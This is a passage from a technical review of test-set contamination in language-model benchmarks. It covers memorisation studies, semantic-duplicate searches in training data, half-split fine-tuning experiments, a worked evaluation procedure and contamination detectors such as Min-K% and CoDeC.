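Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models are a prominent case. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a published set of 500 mathematics problems. They counted how often a model wrote the missing 40% exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. They repeated the test with LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

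| Test | Model | Problem completed exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

One problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect nth power. The prompt was cut off before $2^{24}$, but the general Qwen2.5 7B model completed the question and gave the correct answer, 7. It couldn't have worked out the missing number through mathematical skill, so the problem was almost certainly in its training data.

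This helps explain why Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when other researchers trained them with random rewards. The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives rewards for them. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, rewarding each answer with probability one half whether or not it was correct. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose noticeably, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse. The rewards carried no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the correct answers was already in the model.

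Much of the rise came from the format. The base model did badly when the prompt used a chat layout, and training largely restored the accuracy it had without that layout. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to a quirk of the training algorithm, which corrects a token's probability if it moves more than 20% away from its previous value. A token at 0.50 can hit either limit, 0.40 or 0.60, so upward and downward corrections tend to cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only upward corrections occur. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens likelier, and memorised solutions consist largely of such tokens.

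Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps to test Qwen on uncontaminated data. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, but random rewards brought no reliable gain. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorised problems. However, the new problems are long calculations with decimals, so they differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new. Random rewards might also bring out general methods that help with MATH-500 but not with long arithmetic.

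*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) tested the process more directly and included supervised fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens of text. They trained one copy of each model on clean text. The other copy's text also included the GSM8K test questions and MBPP, a programming test, five times each within the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated copy's score jumped at first, then fell to about the clean copy's level as training continued.

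They then fine-tuned both copies on the benchmarks' ordinary training questions, without any test items. The contaminated copies moved ahead again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points. To find out whether these models had become better at mathematics in general, Kocyigit and Yildirim used GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, as a control benchmark. They calculated:

$$d = (\text{contaminated} - \text{clean})_{\text{GSM8K}} - (\text{contaminated} - \text{clean})_{\text{GSMPlus}}$$

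For example, if a contaminated model leads by 4 points on GSM8K and by 1 on GSMPlus, $d$ is 3, and most of its lead is specific to the leaked test. After supervised fine-tuning, $d$ increased with model size, and contamination gave almost no advantage on GSMPlus. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also gained an advantage on the control benchmark, though a smaller one than on the leaked test, so some of what they had learned was useful beyond that test.

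Each of these gaps is uncertain because GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the margin of error on a difference between two models is 3 to 4 points, roughly the size of the effect. The consistent direction of the gaps across models is better evidence than any single gap.

Other work suggests that the amount of exposure matters. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), models largely forgot benchmark answers inserted early in pretraining, although an effect remained for answers that had appeared 144 times. Those tests did not include later fine-tuning, which might have recovered more of the answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the MATH training set improved a model's predictions on the test set if pretraining had included fewer than ten copies of the test set. With more copies, fine-tuning could make the predictions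 worse, perhaps because it disrupted the model's word-for-word memory of the test set.

Some current base models have memorised far more than Qwen2.5 appeared to. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A model that had memorised the test often continued with the next questions in their original order. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the correct answer.

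| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| TriviaQA | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced a misspelling of "example" from HumanEval. Its OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6% to 14.2% when Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question wrong. The lower score underestimates ERNIE's knowledge, since it could probably have answered many of those questions without having memorised them.

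The low figures for TriviaQA are only partly reassuring, because this method detects only questions that a model recites in full after seeing others from the same test. A model trained on the same trivia scattered across quiz websites, reworded or in a different order, could have learned the answers without reciting the test.

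## Gains on unseen items after training on others from the same benchmark

A model often scores higher on a benchmark after training on other questions from it, even if none of those questions repeats a test question or contains its answer. Researchers create this situation whenever they split a benchmark at random into training and test questions. Because the two sets have so much in common, a gain on the test questions often comes from something other than new knowledge that carries over to new cases.

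### What a random split can measure

A random split gives a good estimate of how a model will do on further questions from the same source, but maybe not on questions about the same subject from another source. The questions in a benchmark share more than their subject. The same people usually wrote them, following the same instructions. Many fit a template, such as "Where was [E] born?", and their answers come from the same short list. In mathematics or programming, one method may solve dozens of them. A model can learn these patterns and methods from the training questions and use them on the test questions.

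Researchers can narrow down the cause of these gains by training a model on half of a benchmark, then testing it on that half (the seen items), the other half (the unseen items) and a control benchmark that tests the same ability. If accuracy improves only on the seen items, the model has probably memorised them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shallow generalization" for improvement on both halves but not on the control. If accuracy improves on all three, the model has learned something that also helps outside the benchmark, which could be a better way of answering rather than new facts.

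Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, had already called a similar pattern benchmark-specific contamination. They considered it by far the least severe kind and warned that small differences between benchmarks can produce it. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored about 36 points higher on the mathematics problems of GSM8K than its score on MathQA, another mathematics test, would predict. They suspect the gap arose because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires an immediate choice among options. The score on a control benchmark can therefore stay flat because the benchmark's format hides a real improvement.

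### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

A semantic duplicate is a training item equivalent in content to a test item but worded or framed differently, like the reworded test questions in the previous section. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on such items soft contamination. To find out how common it is, they searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model.

They first turned each text into a vector, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. They did this for all the data used after pretraining, including about 2 million supervised fine-tuning examples, and for a 1% sample of the pretraining data. For each test item, they then selected the texts with high cosine similarity to it and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each was a semantic duplicate.

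| Benchmark | Content | Test items with an equivalent in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python programs | Semantic duplicates of 100% |
| CodeForces | Programming contest problems | Semantic duplicates of 76% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Few semantic duplicates, but exact copies of at least 49.5% |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | No semantic duplicates found |

Checking more of the texts most similar to a problem turns up more duplicates. The single most similar text was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP problems but only 28% of CodeForces problems. Among the hundred most similar texts, there was a duplicate for 77.5% of CodeForces problems.

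The definition of a duplicate is also broad. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted more than 2,000 of the duplicates by type and found that 63% of those for CodeForces and 43% of those for MBPP were different problems that the same algorithm solves. Another 8% and 23%, respectively, were more general problems. For example, one MBPP problem is to check whether two lists share an element, and its duplicate is to list all the shared elements. Another is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate is the standard exercise of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. A programmer who knows that exercise still has to notice that it applies to the binary string.

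The judge compared only the tasks, not their solutions, so a duplicate might not contain a correct answer. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a function in a C-style language that multiplies by 4/3. Integer division turns 4/3 into 1, so the function returns the wrong volume.

Errors by the judge, Gemini, probably made the counts too low. In a check against human labels, it wrongly accepted about 5% of unrelated MBPP pairs but rejected 16.5% of the pairs in which the training task was more general than the test task. For CodeForces, it missed about 30% of such pairs. False matches can't account for the complete coverage of MBPP, since about 40% of the similar texts it checked were duplicates.

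All these duplicates had passed Olmo 3's filter, which begins by searching for shared 13-word sequences. Only 15% of the CodeForces duplicates and 2% of the MBPP duplicates were nearly word-for-word, so a stricter filter of this kind would probably still miss most of them. Such filters remain standard. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine reports on well-known models and found that every method described in any detail compared strings of text. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared 8-word sequences that flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. The report acknowledges that this search can't find paraphrased or translated test items.

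A filter that compares meaning is feasible. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on Gemini's judgements, and the models found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces duplicates in a validation set. About 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates according to Gemini, but this figure doesn't account for Gemini's own errors.

Developers can't rely on training curves to reveal a leak either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, had entered the model's training data. The developers tracked benchmark scores through a late phase of pretraining and saw no sudden jump on GPQA. The leaked questions may have had little effect, or the effect may have built up gradually.

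### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct with LoRA on half of a benchmark at a time to measure how semantic duplicates affect scores. They trained some copies of the model on the exact test items and others on semantic duplicates they had generated.

- MuSR's authors built each murder mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects, one of whom is guilty. Spiesberger and colleagues had GPT-4 write new stories from the same trees, in some cases after changing the facts about the innocent suspect.
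- For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes.
- For MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 reword each problem and write five different solutions, with a comment explaining each line of code.

They also trained the model on the texts in Olmo 3's training data that were most similar to the test items, excluding duplicates. The controls were True Detective (mystery stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic and HumanEval (programming problems) for MBPP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

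| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same facts, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar texts, no duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
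| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, shuffled, categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts, no duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | New wordings and solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, no duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on 125 mysteries, or on new versions of them, raised accuracy on the other mysteries by 20 to 22 points. With 125 questions in each half, the standard error of a score is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gain. The model did no better on the mysteries it had trained on than on the others, so memorising stories seems to have contributed nothing. The stories can all be solved the same way, because the trees cover each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, and a model that learns to check both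 suspects on these points can do so in every story.

The results were different on ZebraLogic. Exact copies helped on both halves, but semantic duplicates made little difference, and combining all three changes lowered the score by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their written reasoning too different in style from the test.

On MBPP, training on exact copies mainly improved scores on the seen half, as expected from memorisation. Training on new wordings and solutions raised scores on both halves by a similar amount and on HumanEval by almost 12 points, so the improvement was not shallow generalisation. The model may have become a better programmer by training on varied, carefully explained solutions from a much stronger model. The 7-point gain on the unseen half is about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two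 scores are independent, so it is weaker evidence than the MuSR result.

Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates raised the scores on MuSR and MBPP by less than 3 points and lowered the score on ZebraLogic by 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic is not enough. The comparison is a rather weak test for MuSR, because the most similar texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to the mysteries. Among programming problems, very few pairs with a similarity that low were duplicates.

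The training data contained duplicates of the seen half only, so these experiments do not show that a gain on unseen items requires duplicates of those items. For a mystery in the unseen half, a copy of a seen mystery and a rewritten version of it are both just other mysteries from the same source. Newly generated mysteries that match no test item might have worked just as well, but none of the training sets consisted of such stories.

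### A more realistic share of duplicates

A training set made up entirely of benchmark items is unusual, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller share. About 40% of the sampled texts among the 0.1% most similar to an MBPP problem were duplicates of it, which gives an estimated rate per problem of:

$$0.40 \times 0.001 = 0.0004$$

That is 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replacing 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A second training set had four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a clean set had no mysteries. They fine-tuned three base models on each set for ten epochs and sampled 20 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing between two suspects gives 50%.

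| Model | Half | Before training | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

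On unseen mysteries, the models trained with semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained on the clean set. An earlier draft, summarized on co-author Gavin Leech's website under the title *soft contamination*, reported this gain as 13 to 19 points.

The Olmo result is the least secure. Halfway through training, the clean model led on unseen mysteries by 57.4% to 56.5%. Its score then fell to 51.0%, close to guessing, while the other model's score rose to 62.4%. Comparing each model's better score reduces the other model's final lead from 11 points to 5. For the two Qwen models, the clean score was higher at the end than halfway through, so a decline in the clean model can't explain their gains.

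The Qwen models trained on exact copies memorised the seen mysteries almost perfectly and still scored 7 to 12 points higher than the clean models on the unseen ones. A model can evidently memorise items and learn a method from them at the same time. But *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that copies of the MATH test set in pretraining raised the scores of very small models, with at most 344 million parameters, through memorisation alone.

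The duplicate rate used in the experiment is more realistic for some benchmarks than for others. Spiesberger and colleagues took the rate from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common on the internet, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. Their appendix also describes tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP problem among about 350 million texts, which would be far lower than the 4 in 10,000 rate, unless that rate counts only the texts the judge examined. The experiment is good evidence that mixing 5% of benchmark-like items into a fine-tuning set can raise the score on the rest of the benchmark, but weaker evidence about how much of this happens by accident.

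### Other explanations for the gains

Some of the gain on MuSR came from imitating a better reasoner. In the half-split experiments, Olmo 3 was trained on a stronger teacher model's written solutions to the mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues compared two teachers by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on each one's solutions for three epochs.

| Training stories | Teacher: Claude Opus 4.5 | Teacher: GPT-4.1 mini |
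|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score on MuSR | 91.6 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 after exact copies | 87.1 | 82.5 |
| Olmo 3 after new stories from the same facts | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| Olmo 3 after changing the innocent suspect's facts | 85.8 | 81.6 |

The choice of teacher made a difference of more than 4 points, compared with about 1 for the kind of duplicate. With either teacher, Olmo 3 scored slightly below the teacher itself. This is consistent with Olmo 3 having learned the teacher's way of working through a mystery. To separate the effect of the teacher from that of the benchmark, researchers could train Olmo 3 on Opus's solutions to mysteries from an unrelated source.

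A model can even improve on unseen items without training on any correct answers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that uses a benchmark's questions but not its answers. Models trained this way on a random half of MATH-500 scored almost the same on both halves. Because the training data contained no answers, any improvement must have come from what the models could already do.

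The model may have seen some of the "unseen" items in earlier training. About half of the ZebraLogic puzzles appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and every MBPP problem had a semantic duplicate somewhere in the training data. Fine-tuning on one half of MBPP could therefore have elicited solutions to the other half that the model had already stored. This is less likely for MuSR, although a search of 1% of the pretraining data can't rule it out.

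The unchanged control scores are weak evidence that the MuSR gain was shallow. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective, which may be too hard for it, so it could have become noticeably better at mysteries without getting more of these right. Qwen3 8B did improve modestly on True Detective after training with semantic duplicates. The control for ZebraLogic is weak because it tests school science, which better puzzle-solving wouldn't necessarily help with. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend controls on which a model scores well above chance.

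### Half-splits of factual benchmarks

Murder mysteries and logic puzzles contain all the facts needed to solve them, and short programming exercises require skill more than knowledge of particular facts. Training on one item can therefore help a model with all the others. A closed-book factual question usually depends on a fact that the other questions don't supply, so training on half of those questions should give a smaller gain on the other half.

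In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared factual and other benchmarks in this way. They fine-tuned one copy of Phi-2 on general instruction data mixed with half of a benchmark, repeating the benchmark questions five times, and compared it with another copy trained on the instruction data alone.

| Benchmark | Seen half, without benchmark data | Seen half, with it | Unseen half, without benchmark data | Unseen half, with it |
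|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 25.3 | 60.3 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 43.6 | 91.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.6 | 99.5 | 56.6 | 66.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.7 | 91.7 | 42.5 | 44.3 |

Phi-2 learned the answers to the MMLU questions it trained on, but gained less than 2 points on the others. When each training question appeared only once, accuracy on the unseen half was 42.5%, the same as without any MMLU data. The researchers suggest that Phi-2 gained so little because each MMLU question requires highly specific knowledge. This result is what one would expect if learning the answers to some factual questions doesn't supply the answers to others.

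The gains on the unseen halves of GSM8K and TruthfulQA don't contradict this. GSM8K problems share methods, and a model can raise its TruthfulQA score by learning to deny misconceptions. The 10-point gain on ARC is harder to explain. School science covers a limited set of facts, so training on some questions may help with others, and Phi-2 may already have stored many of the facts. The experiment did not measure which facts Phi-2 had stored before training, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It also used a single small model on a subset of MMLU, and a larger model might respond differently.

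A random split of MMLU also leaves shared knowledge between the training and test questions, since two questions about the same law or disease could easily depend on the same fact. For their unlearning experiments, Deeb and Roger therefore grouped MMLU's subjects into ten categories with little information in common and used different categories for training and testing. They also filtered a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, removing questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions. They could split their event dates and invented birthdays at random because those facts are independent.

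Training a model to answer requests about some facts can improve its recall of unrelated facts it has stored. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained small models on facts written as statements, then asked for them in an unfamiliar form, a list entry ending in a colon. Before this test, some models were also trained to answer requests about unrelated facts in five other forms. The table gives the percentage of exact answers to the list entries.

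| Model and facts | Statements only | With earlier practice on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, capitals | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.8 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 99.7 |
| Birth years | 15.0 | 95.2 |

The models without practice had stored the facts. When the researchers reworded the birth-year requests to end in "is", the word that came before the answer in the training statements, accuracy rose from 15.0% to 97.7%. Practice on unrelated facts taught the models how to respond to a new kind of request. Training on half of the questions in a factual benchmark could help with the other half in the same way, but only for facts the model has stored from another source.

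### Broad coverage as a legitimate aim

Spiesberger and colleagues are concerned about shallow generalization, but they consider the basic objection that developers may not need models that generalize far beyond their training data if they can extend that data to cover every common task. A model that writes correct programs is useful whether it works them out or adapts similar ones from its training data. They accept this point, but reply that developers should then say openly that they have dropped the usual assumption that test items are new. They also doubt that even perfect coverage of known tasks would amount to being able to handle unfamiliar ones.

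The objection is especially strong for factual knowledge, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact that its training data doesn't include. Training on every capital city is a good way to teach a model capital cities, and failing to extend to rivers would not make the result shallow.

Coverage does become a problem for measurement if the training data covers the benchmark better than it covers what people actually ask. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when its training data contains an equivalent, and 40% otherwise. If the data covers 76% of a benchmark but only 30% of users' questions, the expected scores are:

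$$\text{Benchmark: } 0.76 \times 0.90 + 0.24 \times 0.40 = 0.78$$

$$\text{Users' questions: } 0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.55$$

The benchmark overstates the model's usefulness by 23 points, although the model can answer every question it gets credit for. More data would close the gap only if it also covered the users' questions.

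## How to tell transferred knowledge from overlap

An evaluator who has both the base model and the fine-tuning data can usually work out where most of a gain on unseen items came from. The evaluator sorts the test questions by whether the base model already contained the relevant facts and whether the fine-tuning data contains them, then trains comparison models that each lack one possible cause of the gain. If the developer keeps the fine-tuning data secret, the evaluator has to infer overlap from the model's behaviour, which is much less reliable.

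### A procedure for evaluators

1. Before fine-tuning, measure what the base model knows about each test question. Sample many answers, with a few solved examples in the prompt to show the format. Comparing the fine-tuned model with this prompted base model removes most of the gain from format, and the samples show which facts fine-tuning could simply have elicited.
2. Search the fine-tuning data for equivalents of each test question. Filters that look for shared word sequences miss most rewordings, so search by meaning and have a person or a strong model check the closest matches. If a thorough search finds nothing, overlap with the fine-tuning data is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer.
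3. Sort the test questions by both results. Elicitation can explain a gain on questions the base model knew, and overlap can explain a gain on questions with an equivalent. A gain on unknown questions without an equivalent needs another explanation.
4. Fine-tune control models on data of the same size and format that doesn't contain the facts under study. If they gain as much as the real model, those facts weren't the cause.
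5. Include invented facts, or facts about events after the end of pretraining. The base model can't have stored them, so this rules out elicitation even of facts that sampling would have missed.
6. Test the model on a control benchmark that covers the same subject but has different authors and a different format. A gain there can't come from habits that only work on the first benchmark.
7. Calculate a confidence interval for the gain in each group, and repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, to see whether chance could have produced the gain.

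The samples used to sort questions into known and unknown must be separate from the answers that set the starting score. Suppose an evaluator labels 600 questions as unknown because the base model got them wrong in a single run, then uses the same run for the starting score. That group starts at zero, so its score cannot fall. If the model has a 10% chance of getting each question right on a new attempt, it will appear to gain about 60 correct answers without any training.

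### Control runs

A useful control is a model tuned on the same number of question-answer pairs, in the same format, but about unrelated facts. The answers in the two training sets should have similar distributions. Otherwise, the model being tested could do better just by learning which answers are common.

Another control keeps the original training questions but pairs each one with the base model's own answer, right or wrong, as Ren and colleagues did in their wrong-answer experiment. A model can't learn new facts from its own answers, so any gain must come from the format or from facts it had already stored. To compare different base models, the evaluator can first give them all the same fine-tuning, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

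A third design trains two models on opposite halves of the same set of facts. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used it to measure how much exposure to a fact changes a score. Each of the 2,048 tasks contains a unique code, four possible values, and a database query or short Python program with a missing value. A private list determines which value belongs to each code, and nothing in the task hints at it.

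For each model and type of task, Singh trained one LoRA addition on the facts for 512 tasks and another on the facts for the other 512. Both also trained on the same kinds of background data. Every task therefore gets two scores, one from a model that trained on its fact and one from a model that trained on 512 similar facts. The effect of exposure is the average difference:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f=1}^{n}\left(\bar{Y}_f^{\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_f^{\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

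Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and each $\bar{Y}_f$ is the share of 16 attempts at task $f$ that were correct. Because both scores come from the same task, differences in difficulty cancel out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Tasks | Trained on the other half | Trained on the task's own fact | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) |
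| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) |

Guessing among four values gives 25% accuracy, so the third column shows that training on hundreds of facts in the same format didn't help with the others. Deeb and Roger found a similar result with invented birthdays, but Singh's larger test is less likely to have missed a small effect. When Singh reworded the tasks, exposure still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points.

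The gains from exposure are modest, given that each fact appeared in 64 training examples. Singh applied the LoRA additions at a reduced scale, between 0.28 and 0.44, which probably weakened their effect. Researchers therefore can't use the sizes of these gains to correct another model's score on another benchmark. The intervals treat the task as the unit, because 16 attempts at one task aren't independent. They don't include variation between training runs, since Singh trained each addition only once.

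### A worked example

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on a 1,000-question test from 400 correct answers to 520. The evaluator finds reworded versions of 60 questions in the training data, then sorts the other 940 by whether the base model could answer them correctly.

| Test questions | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded twin in training | 60 | 24 (40.0%) | 57 (95.0%) | 33 |
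| No twin, known to the base model | 620 | 372 (60.0%) | 455 (73.4%) | 83 |
| No twin, unknown to the base model | 320 | 4 (1.3%) | 8 (2.5%) | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 520 | 120 |

The questions with a twin make up 6% of the test but account for more than a quarter of the gain. A score of 57 out of 60 shows that the model can reliably answer reworded versions of its training questions (the 95% interval is about 86% to 99%). It doesn't show that the model can draw conclusions from those facts, or that all 33 were new to it, because the group mixes facts the base model knew with facts it didn't. Separating the two would help. If the base model had never produced the answers to 20 of the 60 questions and the fine-tuned model got 18 of those right, it would probably have learned most of those 18 facts from the training data.

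If the evaluator removed only the twins, the score would still rise from 376 to 463 out of 940, or by 9.3 percentage points. But 83 of the 87 additional correct answers rely on facts the base model had already learned, so they aren't evidence that knowledge spread to new questions.

The gain of 13.4 points on the known questions is too large to be chance. Even if as many answers as possible had changed in both directions, the 95% interval would run from about 7 to 20 points. But the base model could already produce these answers at least sometimes, so better formatting or recall is enough to explain the gain. The model may still have learned something about these questions, because training on related facts can strengthen its knowledge of a fact it already knew.

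The 320 unknown questions are the best place to look for transferred knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 4 of them correctly instead of zero because the evaluator used separate samples to sort the questions, and a model can occasionally get a question right after failing it in every earlier attempt. To test whether the rise from 4 to 8 is more than noise, the evaluator compares the two runs question by question. If fine-tuning had no effect, each question whose result changed would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

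In the case most favourable to learning, the model kept its four correct answers and added four more. The probability that all four changes would go the same way, up or down, is:

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

If the model instead lost all four of its correct answers and gained eight others, $p$ is 0.39. Noise could easily have produced the rise in either case. With no losses, the model would have needed six new correct answers to bring $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05.

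Eight correct answers out of 320 in this group don't rule out transferred knowledge, but they limit how much there could have been. The 95% interval for the final accuracy is about 1.1% to 4.9%, so the true rate is unlikely to correspond to more than about 16 questions. The evaluator can also read all eight answers. Some may be common answers that the model would give to many questions, and others may have an equivalent in the training data that the search missed.

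Suppose the evaluator also trains a control model on the same number of pairs about unrelated facts. The control model correctly answers 38 of the questions with twins, 449 of the known questions and 7 of the unknown ones, for a total of 494.

| Test questions | Gain of the control model | Further gain of the real model |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded twin in training | 14 | 19 |
| No twin, known | 77 | 6 |
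| No twin, unknown | 3 | 1 |
| All | 94 | 26 |

The control model gets 94 of the 120 additional correct answers without being trained on any of the relevant facts. Of the other 26, 19 are on questions with a twin, which is too large a difference to be chance. The remaining 7 are 6 out of 620 questions in one group and 1 out of 320 in another, and two training runs could easily differ by that much. The facts in the real training set therefore raised the score mainly on questions that tested those same facts.

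### Detection without the training data

Outside evaluators often can't search the training data for shared word sequences, but they can check whether a model completes test questions word for word, as Qwen2.5 did with MATH-500. This check only detects text that the model can recite.

Membership inference uses probabilities to judge whether a model trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures the loss and treats a low value as a sign of training. However, a model also predicts simple or conventional text well without having seen it. The zlib method allows for this by dividing by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, which is small for repetitive text. Another method, Min-K%, looks only at the least likely tokens:

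$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

$M$ is the set of the least probable tokens in the text $x$, usually the lowest 20%. A model tends to assign very low probability to a few tokens in unseen text, and should do so for fewer tokens if it trained on the text.

These signals are weak for a single question. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes membership inference on individual examples as noisy for large models, which is why newer methods combine evidence from a whole dataset. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that Min-K% works well for exact copies but is less reliable for paraphrases. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites research in which small changes in wording changed whether a model was judged contaminated.

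Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced CoDeC, a method that puts other examples from the same dataset in the prompt. If the dataset is new to a model, an example of its style and subject usually makes the next text easier to predict. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt memorised sequences. For each text $x$, CoDeC computes the change in the average log-probability of its tokens:

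$$\Delta(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{another example}) - \log P(x)$$

The contamination score is the percentage of texts for which $\Delta$ is negative. If an added example makes the model less confident on 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models whose training data is public. They reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 50%. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison that included their own method, which needs only the tokens a model outputs.

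| Detector | What it needs | AUC, Zawalski and colleagues | AUC, Lau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Token probabilities | 75.7% | 58.5% |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Zlib | Token probabilities | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| Continuing the text word for word | Output only | – | 73.2% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | Output only | – | 95.2% |

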